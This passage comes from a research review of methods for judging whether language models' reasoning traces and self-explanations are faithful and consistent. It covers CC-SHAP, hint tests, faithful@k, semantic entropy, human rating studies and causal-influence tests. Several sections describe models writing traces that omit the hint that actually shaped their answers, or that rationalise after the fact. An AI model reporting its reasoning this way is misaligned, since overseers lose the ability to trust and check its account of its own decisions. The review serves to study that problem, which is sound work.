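The estimates are Shapley values. The program hides different combinations of words or word fragments and records how the presence of each one changes the probability of the model's output. The average of these changes is that word's contribution, which can be negative. The program then divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, so that the figures for the answer and the explanation are comparable. Because an explanation is longer than an answer, the program repeats this for every word fragment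 in the explanation and averages the results.

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. Suppose the jacket's price, discount and coupon contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the answer, but 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to the explanation, as they might in the omission trace. The score is:

**(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0) / (√0.34 × √0.52) ≈ 0.86**

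If the explanation's contributions were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the score would be 0.97. CC-SHAP could therefore register the forgotten coupon without a reference solution or a judge to read the trace. Real scores are much lower than these invented ones. Parcalabescu and Frank report model averages from −0.21 to 0.35 on three tasks. The method is slow, taking about four minutes per example.

Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful model would pass these tests, but so might a model that produces its answers and explanations through different internal processes that happen to agree. They think CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings because it traces outputs back to inputs, but that a real test of faithfulness would have to examine the model's internals.

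### Disagreement between the tests

If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should agree on which models are more faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of traces that each of five tests classified as faithful on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

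| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Truncation | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Planted mistake | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The chat version of LLaMA 2 scores as more faithful than the base version on the hint and paraphrasing tests and less faithful on the other three. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, gets only perfect scores and zeros because it hardly reacts to changes in its input. It passes the tests in which the answer should stay the same and fails those in which the answer should change, so its scores are almost useless for judging its reasoning.

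The tests also give conflicting results on whether larger models are more faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, which they took as a sign that the larger model was less faithful. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with the counterfactual metrics and found that larger models were more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models did better. It measured how often an edit that a model generates as its explanation changes the model's prediction, and the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend with size.

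These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "faithfulness" for two different properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. A larger model can often answer without a written trace, so it scores worse on truncation tests, but it may still be better at reporting which words in the question mattered.

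### Does omitting the hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues use the hint results, among other evidence, to argue that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation of how the model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They think chains of thought help people communicate with models and do not want developers to abandon them, but they want researchers to verify a chain of thought before relying on it, preferably with experiments on the model's internal values.

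Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at ACL in July 2026, that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves many parts working at once, and a short text has to leave most of it out. A trace that describes some of the real influences but omits the professor is incomplete, but it may be faithful about the influences it does describe.

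They first repeated the hint test on three small models, using a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares beside an option as hints. The test flagged roughly 80% or more of the traces where the model switched its answer. They then ran two other tests on the flagged traces. The first replaced the trace with a single "..." and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. The second trained the model to forget one step of the trace at a time, and counted the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without a trace.

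For every task and hint, the forgetting test classified more than half of the flagged Llama-3.2-3B traces it could evaluate as faithful. But the results varied widely, and neither test classified any of the 83 flagged traces that Gemma-3-4B wrote for one set of yes/no questions with the professor hint as faithful.

Even the favourable results do not show that the traces explain the answers. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to write a bad argument for $60, and the model then answers $60 because of that argument. Deleting the trace would change the answer, so the trace would pass the filler test. The trace is causally faithful in the sense that the answer depends on it, but it omits what the shopper would most want to know, that the hint led the model to argue for $60.

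Zaman and Srivastava provide better evidence of this dependence by separating two effects of the hint. They measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the trace the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but inserting the trace the model wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, inserting that trace raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models, even though the inserted traces did not acknowledge the hint. The traces were therefore not just rationalisations added after the decision. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the post-hoc account better.

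They also ask whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Their metric, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k traces does so. For each question, they generate 128 traces and keep the n traces that lead to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, then:

**faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n, and the final score is the average over questions. If 4 of 40 traces mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88.

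With the professor hint, Gemma's faithful@16 was close to 0.9, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is consistent with incompleteness. They argue that if models were only occasionally faithful by chance, the scores should rise similarly for every hint.

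This argument is weaker than the rest of their case. As the example shows, faithful@k rises steeply even if the model mentions the hint at random in one trace in ten, and it would stay nearly flat for a hint that the model almost never mentions. The language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also unreliable. On 100 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 31% of the real mentions and wrongly reported one in 11% of the traces without any. If such errors were independent, 16 traces with no mention would produce at least one false report about 85% of the time. The flat scores for the other hints suggest that the judge did not make this error everywhere, but the error may have inflated the professor results. The filler and forgetting results are more reliable because they persisted when the researchers excluded every trace that contained words from the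 hint.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a useful trace need not describe every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava do not challenge some of the original evidence, such as the silent correction from 16 to 13 in the triangle problem. They do establish that a model's failure to mention a hint is not enough to show that the written steps played no part in its answer.

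### What a reader cannot see

Even a perfect faithfulness score would not predict what readers think of a trace. Zaman and Srivastava's earlier paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), defines a faithfulness metric as a function of the question, the answer, the explanation and the model. Readers see the first three, but not how the model would behave if the question or the trace were different.

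A model that calculated the jacket's price and one that recalled it could write the same complete trace. A perfect metric would have to distinguish the two models, but a shopper reading their traces would have no reason to trust one more than the other. She could guess which steps had mattered, as researchers have asked readers to do, but she could not check her guess.

Readers' trust and a faithfulness metric could still be correlated for other reasons, though not necessarily in the direction developers want. On easy questions, a model can often answer without its trace, so it gets a low truncation score, while readers may be confident because they already know the answer.

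The example of the sweeping man shows that an explanation may reveal little about what influenced the model's answer. "He is sweeping the ground, so he is outdoors" is reasonable, and most readers would probably accept it. They would need to see the model's response to the same text without the word "greyish" to discover that this word had changed the answer.

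## Comparing metric scores with people's ratings

The annotators who helped validate coherence metrics looked for errors because researchers had asked them to. Other researchers have compared automatic scores with ratings from ordinary people, but those people usually rated something simpler than a reasoning trace. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,976 people to evaluate metrics of a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model gives similar answers when asked the same question several times.

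### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. Sampling-based metrics collect several answers and measure how well they agree. The hard part is deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. "The jacket costs $50" agrees with "You'd pay fifty dollars", though they share no words, but disagrees with "The jacket costs $60", which differs by only one word.

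Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an NLI model to put answers with the same meaning into one group. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

**semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g), summed over the groups g**

Here p(g) is the probability that an answer belongs to group g. If all ten answers are $50, there is only one group and the entropy is 0. If eight are $50 and two are $60, and the program estimates the probabilities from those shares, the entropy is 0.50. An even split between $50 and $60 gives 0.69.

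A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. If it fails to apply the coupon every time, it will answer $60 ten times and get a perfect score. Researchers still tend to judge these metrics by how well they predict whether an answer is correct. Wu and colleagues object that consistency is a separate property from accuracy, even if it may help to predict it, and that people's judgments of meaning are the right standard for consistency. Metrics that compare only final answers also ignore the reasoning, so they would give the complete, omission and contradiction traces a perfect score because all three end at $50.

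### Token probabilities

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A method that needs less computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. If the chosen token has probability p, its uncertainty is −ln p. A related measure is the entropy of the whole distribution, which uses the same formula as semantic entropy but sums over possible tokens instead of groups of answers.

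Suppose a model writes "The jacket costs $50" as five tokens. It gives each of the first four tokens a probability of 0.99. For the last token, it gives "50" a probability of 0.6, "60" 0.3 and "45" 0.1. The uncertainty of the last token is 0.51 and its entropy is 0.90. The average uncertainty over the five tokens is 0.11, so a metric that uses the average would barely reflect the uncertainty about the price.

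A metric that takes the maximum would show it, but the maximum can also come from a word choice that doesn't affect the meaning. If the model were equally likely to write "costs" or "is", that token would have an uncertainty of 0.69, higher than the price's.

Wu and colleagues used four measures for each token: its probability p, −ln p, the entropy, and a ratio from research on adversarial attacks that compares the model's raw scores for its top four candidates. They took the mean, sum, minimum and maximum of each measure over the response, giving 16 scores. Like the CCT, these scores are unavailable for models whose developers withhold the probabilities.

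### How people rated the answers

Half of the 100 prompts came from CoQA, a set of questions about short stories that researchers often use to test consistency metrics. The other half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Wu and colleagues removed coding questions, which participants might not have been able to judge, along with requests for very long answers and several other kinds of prompt. They divided the prompts among three small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, and generated ten responses to each prompt.

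Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there were 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were unique. Each participant rated five pairs from different prompts on a six-point scale, from 0 for completely dissimilar to 5 for completely equivalent. A 3 meant that the texts were roughly equivalent but some important information differed or was missing. At least five people rated each pair.

The researchers turned these ratings into scores at three levels. A pair's similarity, s, is the average of its n ratings after dropping the highest and the lowest:

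**s(a, b) = (sum of the remaining ratings) / (n − 2)**

If five people rate a pair 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, the score is (4 + 4 + 3)/3, or about 3.67. A response's consistency is its average similarity to the other responses to the same prompt, where m is the number of responses:

**C(rᵢ) = Σ s(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (m − 1), summed over all j other than i**

The prompt's consistency is the average over its responses:

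**C(prompt) = Σ C(rᵢ) / m**

Eight of the ten jacket answers are $50 and two are $60. If people rate a pair of answers 5 when the prices match and 3 when they differ, each $50 answer has a consistency of (7 × 5 + 2 × 3)/9, or 4.56, and each $60 answer has (1 × 5 + 8 × 3)/9, or 3.22. The prompt's consistency is the average over all ten answers, 4.29.

The researchers calculated the model's consistency from people's ratings of pairs of responses. No participant saw all ten responses together or said how consistent the model seemed. Participants also did not read any reasoning, judge whether an answer was right or say whether they trusted it. The responses were short, averaging 53 tokens. The study therefore tests whether metrics can detect that two short answers mean the same thing, which is only one part of how a reader might judge a model's reliability.

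### How closely the metrics matched

Wu and colleagues tested four existing similarity measures on individual pairs. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, while the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares representations of whole texts. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with people's ratings, which is 1 if the measure and the ratings rank the pairs in the same order.

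| Model | Prompts | Average response (tokens) | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | CoQA | 19 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Real users | 37 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama | CoQA | 19 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Real users | 46 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Real users | 134 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
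| All | Both | 53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The correlations are lower for real users' prompts in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not investigate why, but they speculate that researchers have concentrated too much on artificial test sets. Response length may also matter. Mistral's CoQA responses were about as long as Llama's responses to real users, and the metrics did no better on them, even though the questions came from the artificial set. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that many metrics for chatbots similarly work poorly on longer conversations. If length is the cause, reasoning-consistency metrics would probably do even worse on reasoning traces with hundreds of steps.

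Repeated answers complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Gemma's and Llama's pairs were duplicates or contained two identical responses, compared with about a tenth of Mistral's. The correlations appear to cover all 4,500 pairs, and identical responses presumably count as a 5. Any metric can detect identical texts, so repeated answers would raise the correlations most for the models that produced the most of them.

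The overall correlations may also slightly overstate how well the metrics agree with people's ratings. Participants rated CoQA pairs about one point higher than pairs from real conversations, so a metric that only distinguished the two sets of prompts would still correlate somewhat with the ratings. This may be why all four overall correlations are higher than the average of the six rows above them.

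At the level of responses, USE was again the best existing metric, with a correlation of 0.80 (the paper also gives 0.81). The best single probability score, the maximum entropy, reached 0.75. A weighted combination of all 16 scores reached 0.82, and it tied with USE at the prompt level too. Once fitted, the combination can score a response without generating nine more. However, the researchers chose its weights to match people's ratings, whereas USE was not fitted to them. They tested the combination on held-out data but do not say whether they kept all ten responses to a prompt together. If they did not, the weights could have been fitted to responses very similar to those in the test data.

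### The ceiling from noisy ratings

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing metrics differ meaningfully from human judgment and recommend that researchers use human ratings more often. But a correlation of 0.80 can be close to the highest any metric could reach, because human ratings are noisy.

In a side experiment, the researchers showed 20 people pairs of identical responses. Seventeen rated them completely equivalent, but the other three gave ratings of 4, 3 and 0. Mehri and colleagues describe similar inconsistency in ratings of chatbots, including annotators whose scores changed with their mood.

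The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest coming from noise. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64. Now imagine a metric with no noise that tracks the real differences perfectly. Its variance is 0.64, so its standard deviation is 0.8. Its covariance with the ratings is also 0.64, because it is unrelated to the noise. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

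**0.64 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.80**

This is the square root of the reliability. If the metric is noisy too, the ceiling is lower:

**highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)**

With a metric reliability of 0.81, for example, it would be 0.72. The formula applies strictly only to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, but it is also a reasonable guide to Spearman correlations.

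Wu and colleagues report neither the reliability of their ratings nor a ceiling, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is due to the metrics. The combined score's 0.82 implies a reliability of at least about 0.67, since the ceiling can't be below an observed correlation, apart from sampling error. If the reliability were 0.70, the ceiling would be 0.84 and the best metrics would have almost no room to improve, whereas a reliability of 0.95 would raise the ceiling to 0.97 and mean that most of the gap was due to the metrics.

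The higher figure may be more accurate for whole responses, because each response's score averages its similarity to nine others, which should cancel out much of the noise in individual ratings. Scores for single pairs aren't averaged this way, and people may disagree more about long, open-ended answers than about short answers to questions on a story. If so, noisier ratings could explain part of the drop between CoQA and real conversations.

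The researchers' recommendation depends on the same missing number, the reliability of the ratings. The ratings of two independent panels would correlate at the reliability itself, not its square root. If the reliability were 0.70, a second panel's ratings would correlate with the first panel's at 0.70, so the combined score, which correlates with them at 0.82, would predict them better. A second panel would be the better predictor only if the reliability were above 0.82. The correlation alone therefore does not show that the metrics are "sufficiently imperfect" to require more human evaluation, as the researchers claim, although this does not mean the metrics are good enough.

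### Counterfactual explanations

Metric scores match people's ratings much less closely for some other kinds of explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that show how an input would have to change for a model to make a different prediction. An explanation might say that a classifier would have called a poisonous mushroom edible if the mushroom had smelled different. The classifiers, which were not language models, used tables of data to predict whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease.

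The researchers computed seven metrics for 85 explanations. Some measured how many features the explanation changed and by how much. Others measured whether the altered case resembled the training data, whether the changed features were related to one another, or whether those features influenced the model most. The "trust score" measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class, not how much people trust the explanation.

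The 167 participants rated each explanation on whether it was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Because these five ratings tended to correlate, the researchers averaged them into a quality score. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

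Correlations were stronger within individual datasets, but their directions conflicted. For mushrooms, four metrics correlated negatively with quality or some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), including diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are. For obesity, diversity's correlations were positive, and for heart disease no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, people's preferences were the opposite of those described. Either way, the preferences in the two datasets conflict.

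Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations in five types of statistical model. Every type with a reported result predicted ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean. In the heart disease example they present in detail, the best combination explained 33% of the variance in satisfaction, compared with an average of 7% for the same type of model. The 33% is probably too optimistic because it is the best of 127 attempts.

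With just 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was 0.50 or stronger. The researchers argue that a weaker correlation would be of little practical use, which is fair if the question is whether a metric can replace people's ratings.

But the reliability of the ratings limits the observable correlation here too. The paper describes the reliability of its averaged ratings as modest but gives no figure. If it were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.5, at the edge of what the study could detect. The results are good evidence that no single metric can stand in for ratings across these datasets, but they do not rule out useful relationships within one of them.

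### Explanations that match people but not the model

People can also largely agree with an explanation that is a poor guide to the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain their own text classifications. They found that the explanations largely correlated with human judgment but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

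Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had earlier run a smaller version with three models. The models classified food recall notices by type of hazard and film review excerpts as positive or negative, then named the phrases that had influenced them most. The researchers compared these phrases with ones that people had marked as important, and with estimates of each word's influence based on the model's internal values.

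For the recall notices, the phrases the models chose correlated with the people's choices and with some of the internal estimates. This is not surprising, because a notice often has one decisive word, such as "salmonella". In the film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out, the models' phrases still overlapped with the people's to varying degrees but did not correlate with any of the internal estimates. Randl and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most probable explanation given their training data, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' account of why such explanations are plausible.

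The internal estimates are also an imperfect record of the decision. They often give high importance to punctuation. When the researchers hid words from the models to see which ones changed the classification, the estimates were no more faithful than the models' own explanations. A mismatch between the two therefore does not show which is wrong.

The researchers also asked the models for counterfactual explanations. In the recall notices, Llama 3 sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", a plausible edit that should not change the classification because both are biological hazards. Only 29% of Llama's edits to the notices changed its classification, compared with 94% of its edits to film reviews. In their later paper, Randl and colleagues solved this problem by generating several edits and keeping one that changed the classification.

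### Correct explanations and understanding

An explanation that is right about a model may still not help people understand it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) tested this with 200 participants, who had to predict whether an AI would put a line graph in class A or class B. The AI was not real. The researchers built each graph from a random line plus a peak for class A or a valley for class B, so they knew exactly what determined the class.

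A heat map on the graph highlighted the part that supposedly mattered. One group of participants saw heat maps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it overlapped with the peak or valley by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's decision after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

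| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants given fully correct explanations did better than those given explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Individual results varied widely around the average of 69%. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many others did little better than guessing. The heat map only showed participants where to look, so they had to work out for themselves what mattered there. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule correctly, though some of the others may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

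Participants' ratings of their own understanding gave little indication of who had understood. Among those shown fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown explanations that were 70% correct, 40% agreed, even though their average accuracy was close to chance. The correlations between ratings and accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the first group and mostly near zero in the others.

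Baer and colleagues deliberately chose graphs that participants could not interpret from prior knowledge. People reading a trace about something they already understand, such as a shop discount, may get more from a correct explanation, or need it less. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat ratings as the final standard. Even a perfect measure of correctness could have correlated weakly with people's sense of understanding, because that sense was mistaken.

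### What a low correlation proves

A low correlation in a large enough study with reliable ratings shows that the metric's scores cannot replace those ratings on that material. This refutes a developer's claim that people will find an explanation more satisfying because it scores higher. The metric may still measure what its designers intended, and its scores may still have some relationship with the ratings.

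Opposite relationships can cancel out, as they did for diversity in the counterfactual study. A relationship can also disappear when the explanations are too similar in quality. If Baer and colleagues had tested only explanations at 55% and 70% correctness, they would have found almost no effect on accuracy and might have concluded that correctness was irrelevant. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) review a similar pattern in metrics for generated text, which were better at identifying poor systems than at separating mediocre from good ones. A metric's correlation with ratings could therefore fall as models improve, even if the metric stays the same.

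Small samples add more uncertainty. With 30 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.52, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Different datasets can also produce contradictory results. Oliva and colleagues cite two comparisons of ROUGE variants on different data, and the simplest variant matched people's judgments of summaries worst in one and best in the other.

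Participants in the consistency study rated similarity of meaning, which USE is designed to measure. Any disagreement between USE scores and their ratings is therefore a fault in USE, except where noise in the ratings explains it.

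## Whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones

Someone who reads a trace to learn how a model reached its answer has to work out which steps influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). Participants saw a model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and had to pick the earlier sentence that had influenced it. They were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

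### Defining influence by removal

Levy and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. A step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one, and keeping everything else, changes the meaning of what the model writes next. If M stands for the next sentence the model writes, then:

**step c influences step t if M(question, steps 1 to t − 1) and M(question, steps 1 to t − 1 without c) differ in meaning**

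Step c cannot be the one immediately before t. If the researchers removed that step, the model would continue from the same text it had when it first wrote the step, and would write it again.

To rule out chance differences, the researchers made the model always choose its most probable next token. Another language model then compared the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change, a rating of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

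This definition leaves out logical support, where one sentence is a reason to believe another. Suppose the researchers delete the first sentence of the complete jacket trace, which calculates the $60 sale price, and the model still ends with "The jacket costs $50" because it can do the sum unaided. By the removal test, the first sentence had no causal influence on the last, but it still gives the last one logical support because the $50 follows from the $60.

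### The sprint question

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between four earlier steps:

- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
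- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

Participants also got a hint, which was the start of the sentence the model wrote when the influential step was missing. Here it was "So first, maybe I should find ...".

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that contains the 60 metres. When the researchers removed C, the model no longer wrote a sentence that meant the same as the target. It still did when they removed B, presumably because the figure was also in the question.

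### How people did

The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers paid bonuses for high scores. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, drawn from 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school maths problems. Each question listed one influential step and three others picked at random from the steps without influence.

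Participants averaged 14.5 right answers (29.0%), compared with 12.5 expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants did no better if they had a science or technology background, had a master's degree, used AI often or already knew about reasoning traces. Spending longer on a question did not help either, although the median time was 44 seconds.

Participants were not just guessing, though. They got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, and with 80 participants, 20.9% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck. On the Qwen questions, they systematically favored steps that the removal test counted as irrelevant. However, a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap between the models, because there were only about 25 questions for each and the statistical comparison allowed for differences between participants but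 not between questions. The results therefore don't establish that Qwen's traces are generally more misleading.

Participants also agreed with one another far more than guessing would allow. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option. That majority choice was right on 40% of the 25 questions, and the most common choice was right on 40% of all 50. (The abstract gives 42% for the high-agreement questions, but this is not a possible score on 25 questions, since ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%.)

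### What the removal test counts as a change

If participants agreed with one another but not with the test, they may have been responding to something real that the test does not measure. The most obvious possibility is whether one step logically supports another. The table shows four of the questions on which at least half the participants agreed.

| Problem | Target sentence | Most common choice | Correct answer | Model's new sentence |
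|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a house | "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value..." |
| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep | "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has..." |
| Price of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
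| Dance class | "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." |

In the house problem, most participants chose a step that makes the same point as the target. In the sheep problem, they chose one of the two facts the target multiplies together. These are sensible answers to the question "What is this sentence based on?", but they count as wrong on the test because the model wrote much the same thing without those steps.

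The test may also miss some causal influence in the sheep problem. The ratio between Charleston and Seattle also appears in the question and in one other step of the trace. If a model uses several copies of a fact, removing one may change nothing, and the test will show no influence from that copy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in models, which could still recover the correct answer from the other steps after researchers intervened on a single important one. Some of the participants' "wrong" answers may therefore name steps that the model did use.

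The test can also count a change that leaves the argument intact. In the dance problem, the target divides 16 by 4 to get a quarter of it, and the new sentence starts to multiply 16 by 0.25, which is the same calculation. Participants happened to get this one right, so the test's sensitivity to wording does not always count against them.

Always choosing the most probable token makes such changes more likely. Suppose a model gives a 51% probability to starting its next sentence with "Each" and 49% to starting it with "So". Removing a filler phrase could make "So" more probable and produce a completely different sentence, even though the probabilities barely changed. In another case, removing a step could cut the probability of "Each" from 95% to 55%, and the model would still write the same sentence. The similarity ratings filter out small rewordings, but they don't separate a change of argument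 from a change in the order of the model's points. In the sprint problem, a model that begins "So first, maybe I should find ..." may well mention the 60 metres a sentence later.

None of this accounts for the glasses problem. According to the removal test, "Okay, let's see" affected whether the model stopped to check its work 17 sentences later. A reader could not discover this by following the argument, because the phrase isn't part of it.

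### Why the causal links matter

Levy and colleagues ask whether the text explains the model's process, and they think readers must recognise its causal links for it to do so. They would therefore not accept logical support as a substitute. A reader who gets the links wrong cannot tell what strategy the model used, which information it relied on or how it got from the premises to the conclusion, and any further inference about the process rests on the same mistake. The instructions were also to identify the step whose absence would change the target, not the step that justified it.

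The study's results are a good reason not to treat a trace as a record of the computation. The claim that a model wrote one sentence because of an earlier one is causal, and it can be false even if the later sentence follows perfectly from the earlier one. People with a degree, an incentive and a hint were usually wrong about such claims, at least as the removal test defines them, on problems they could easily solve themselves.

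The reply gives less support to the broader conclusions. Levy and colleagues describe reasoning models as a new kind of language user, whose rules differ from ours, but they did not give participants the same task with human-written text. It is hard to see how they could have, since nobody can delete one sentence from a person's train of thought and rerun it. Readers might be just as bad at guessing which of a colleague's remarks caused the next one. The low scores therefore show that readers cannot identify this kind of influence in these traces, but not that the difficulty is specific to AI.

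### Other ways to measure influence

Levy and colleagues treat the removal test's results as the true dependencies in the model's process. Other methods can give different results. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used three of them on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

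Their main method, resampling, measures a sentence's effect on the final answer rather than on the next sentence. The model continues 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. The researchers keep the continuations from before it that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, and compare the final answers. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

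**importance = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over the possible answers a**

P(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and Q(a) is the share when the original stays. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 90% of the time with the original sentence but 50% with a replacement. The original sentence's importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that made no difference to these shares would score 0.

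One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, jumps. Bogdan and colleagues note that truncation tests miss this turning point because they make the model answer immediately, before it has done the conversion.

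Across the traces, sentences that planned the next stage or expressed doubt about an earlier one had more counterfactual importance than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. This makes the result for the sprint question less surprising. "Let me break this down step by step" contains no information about James, but it is a kind of plan, and plans seem to influence the steps that follow.

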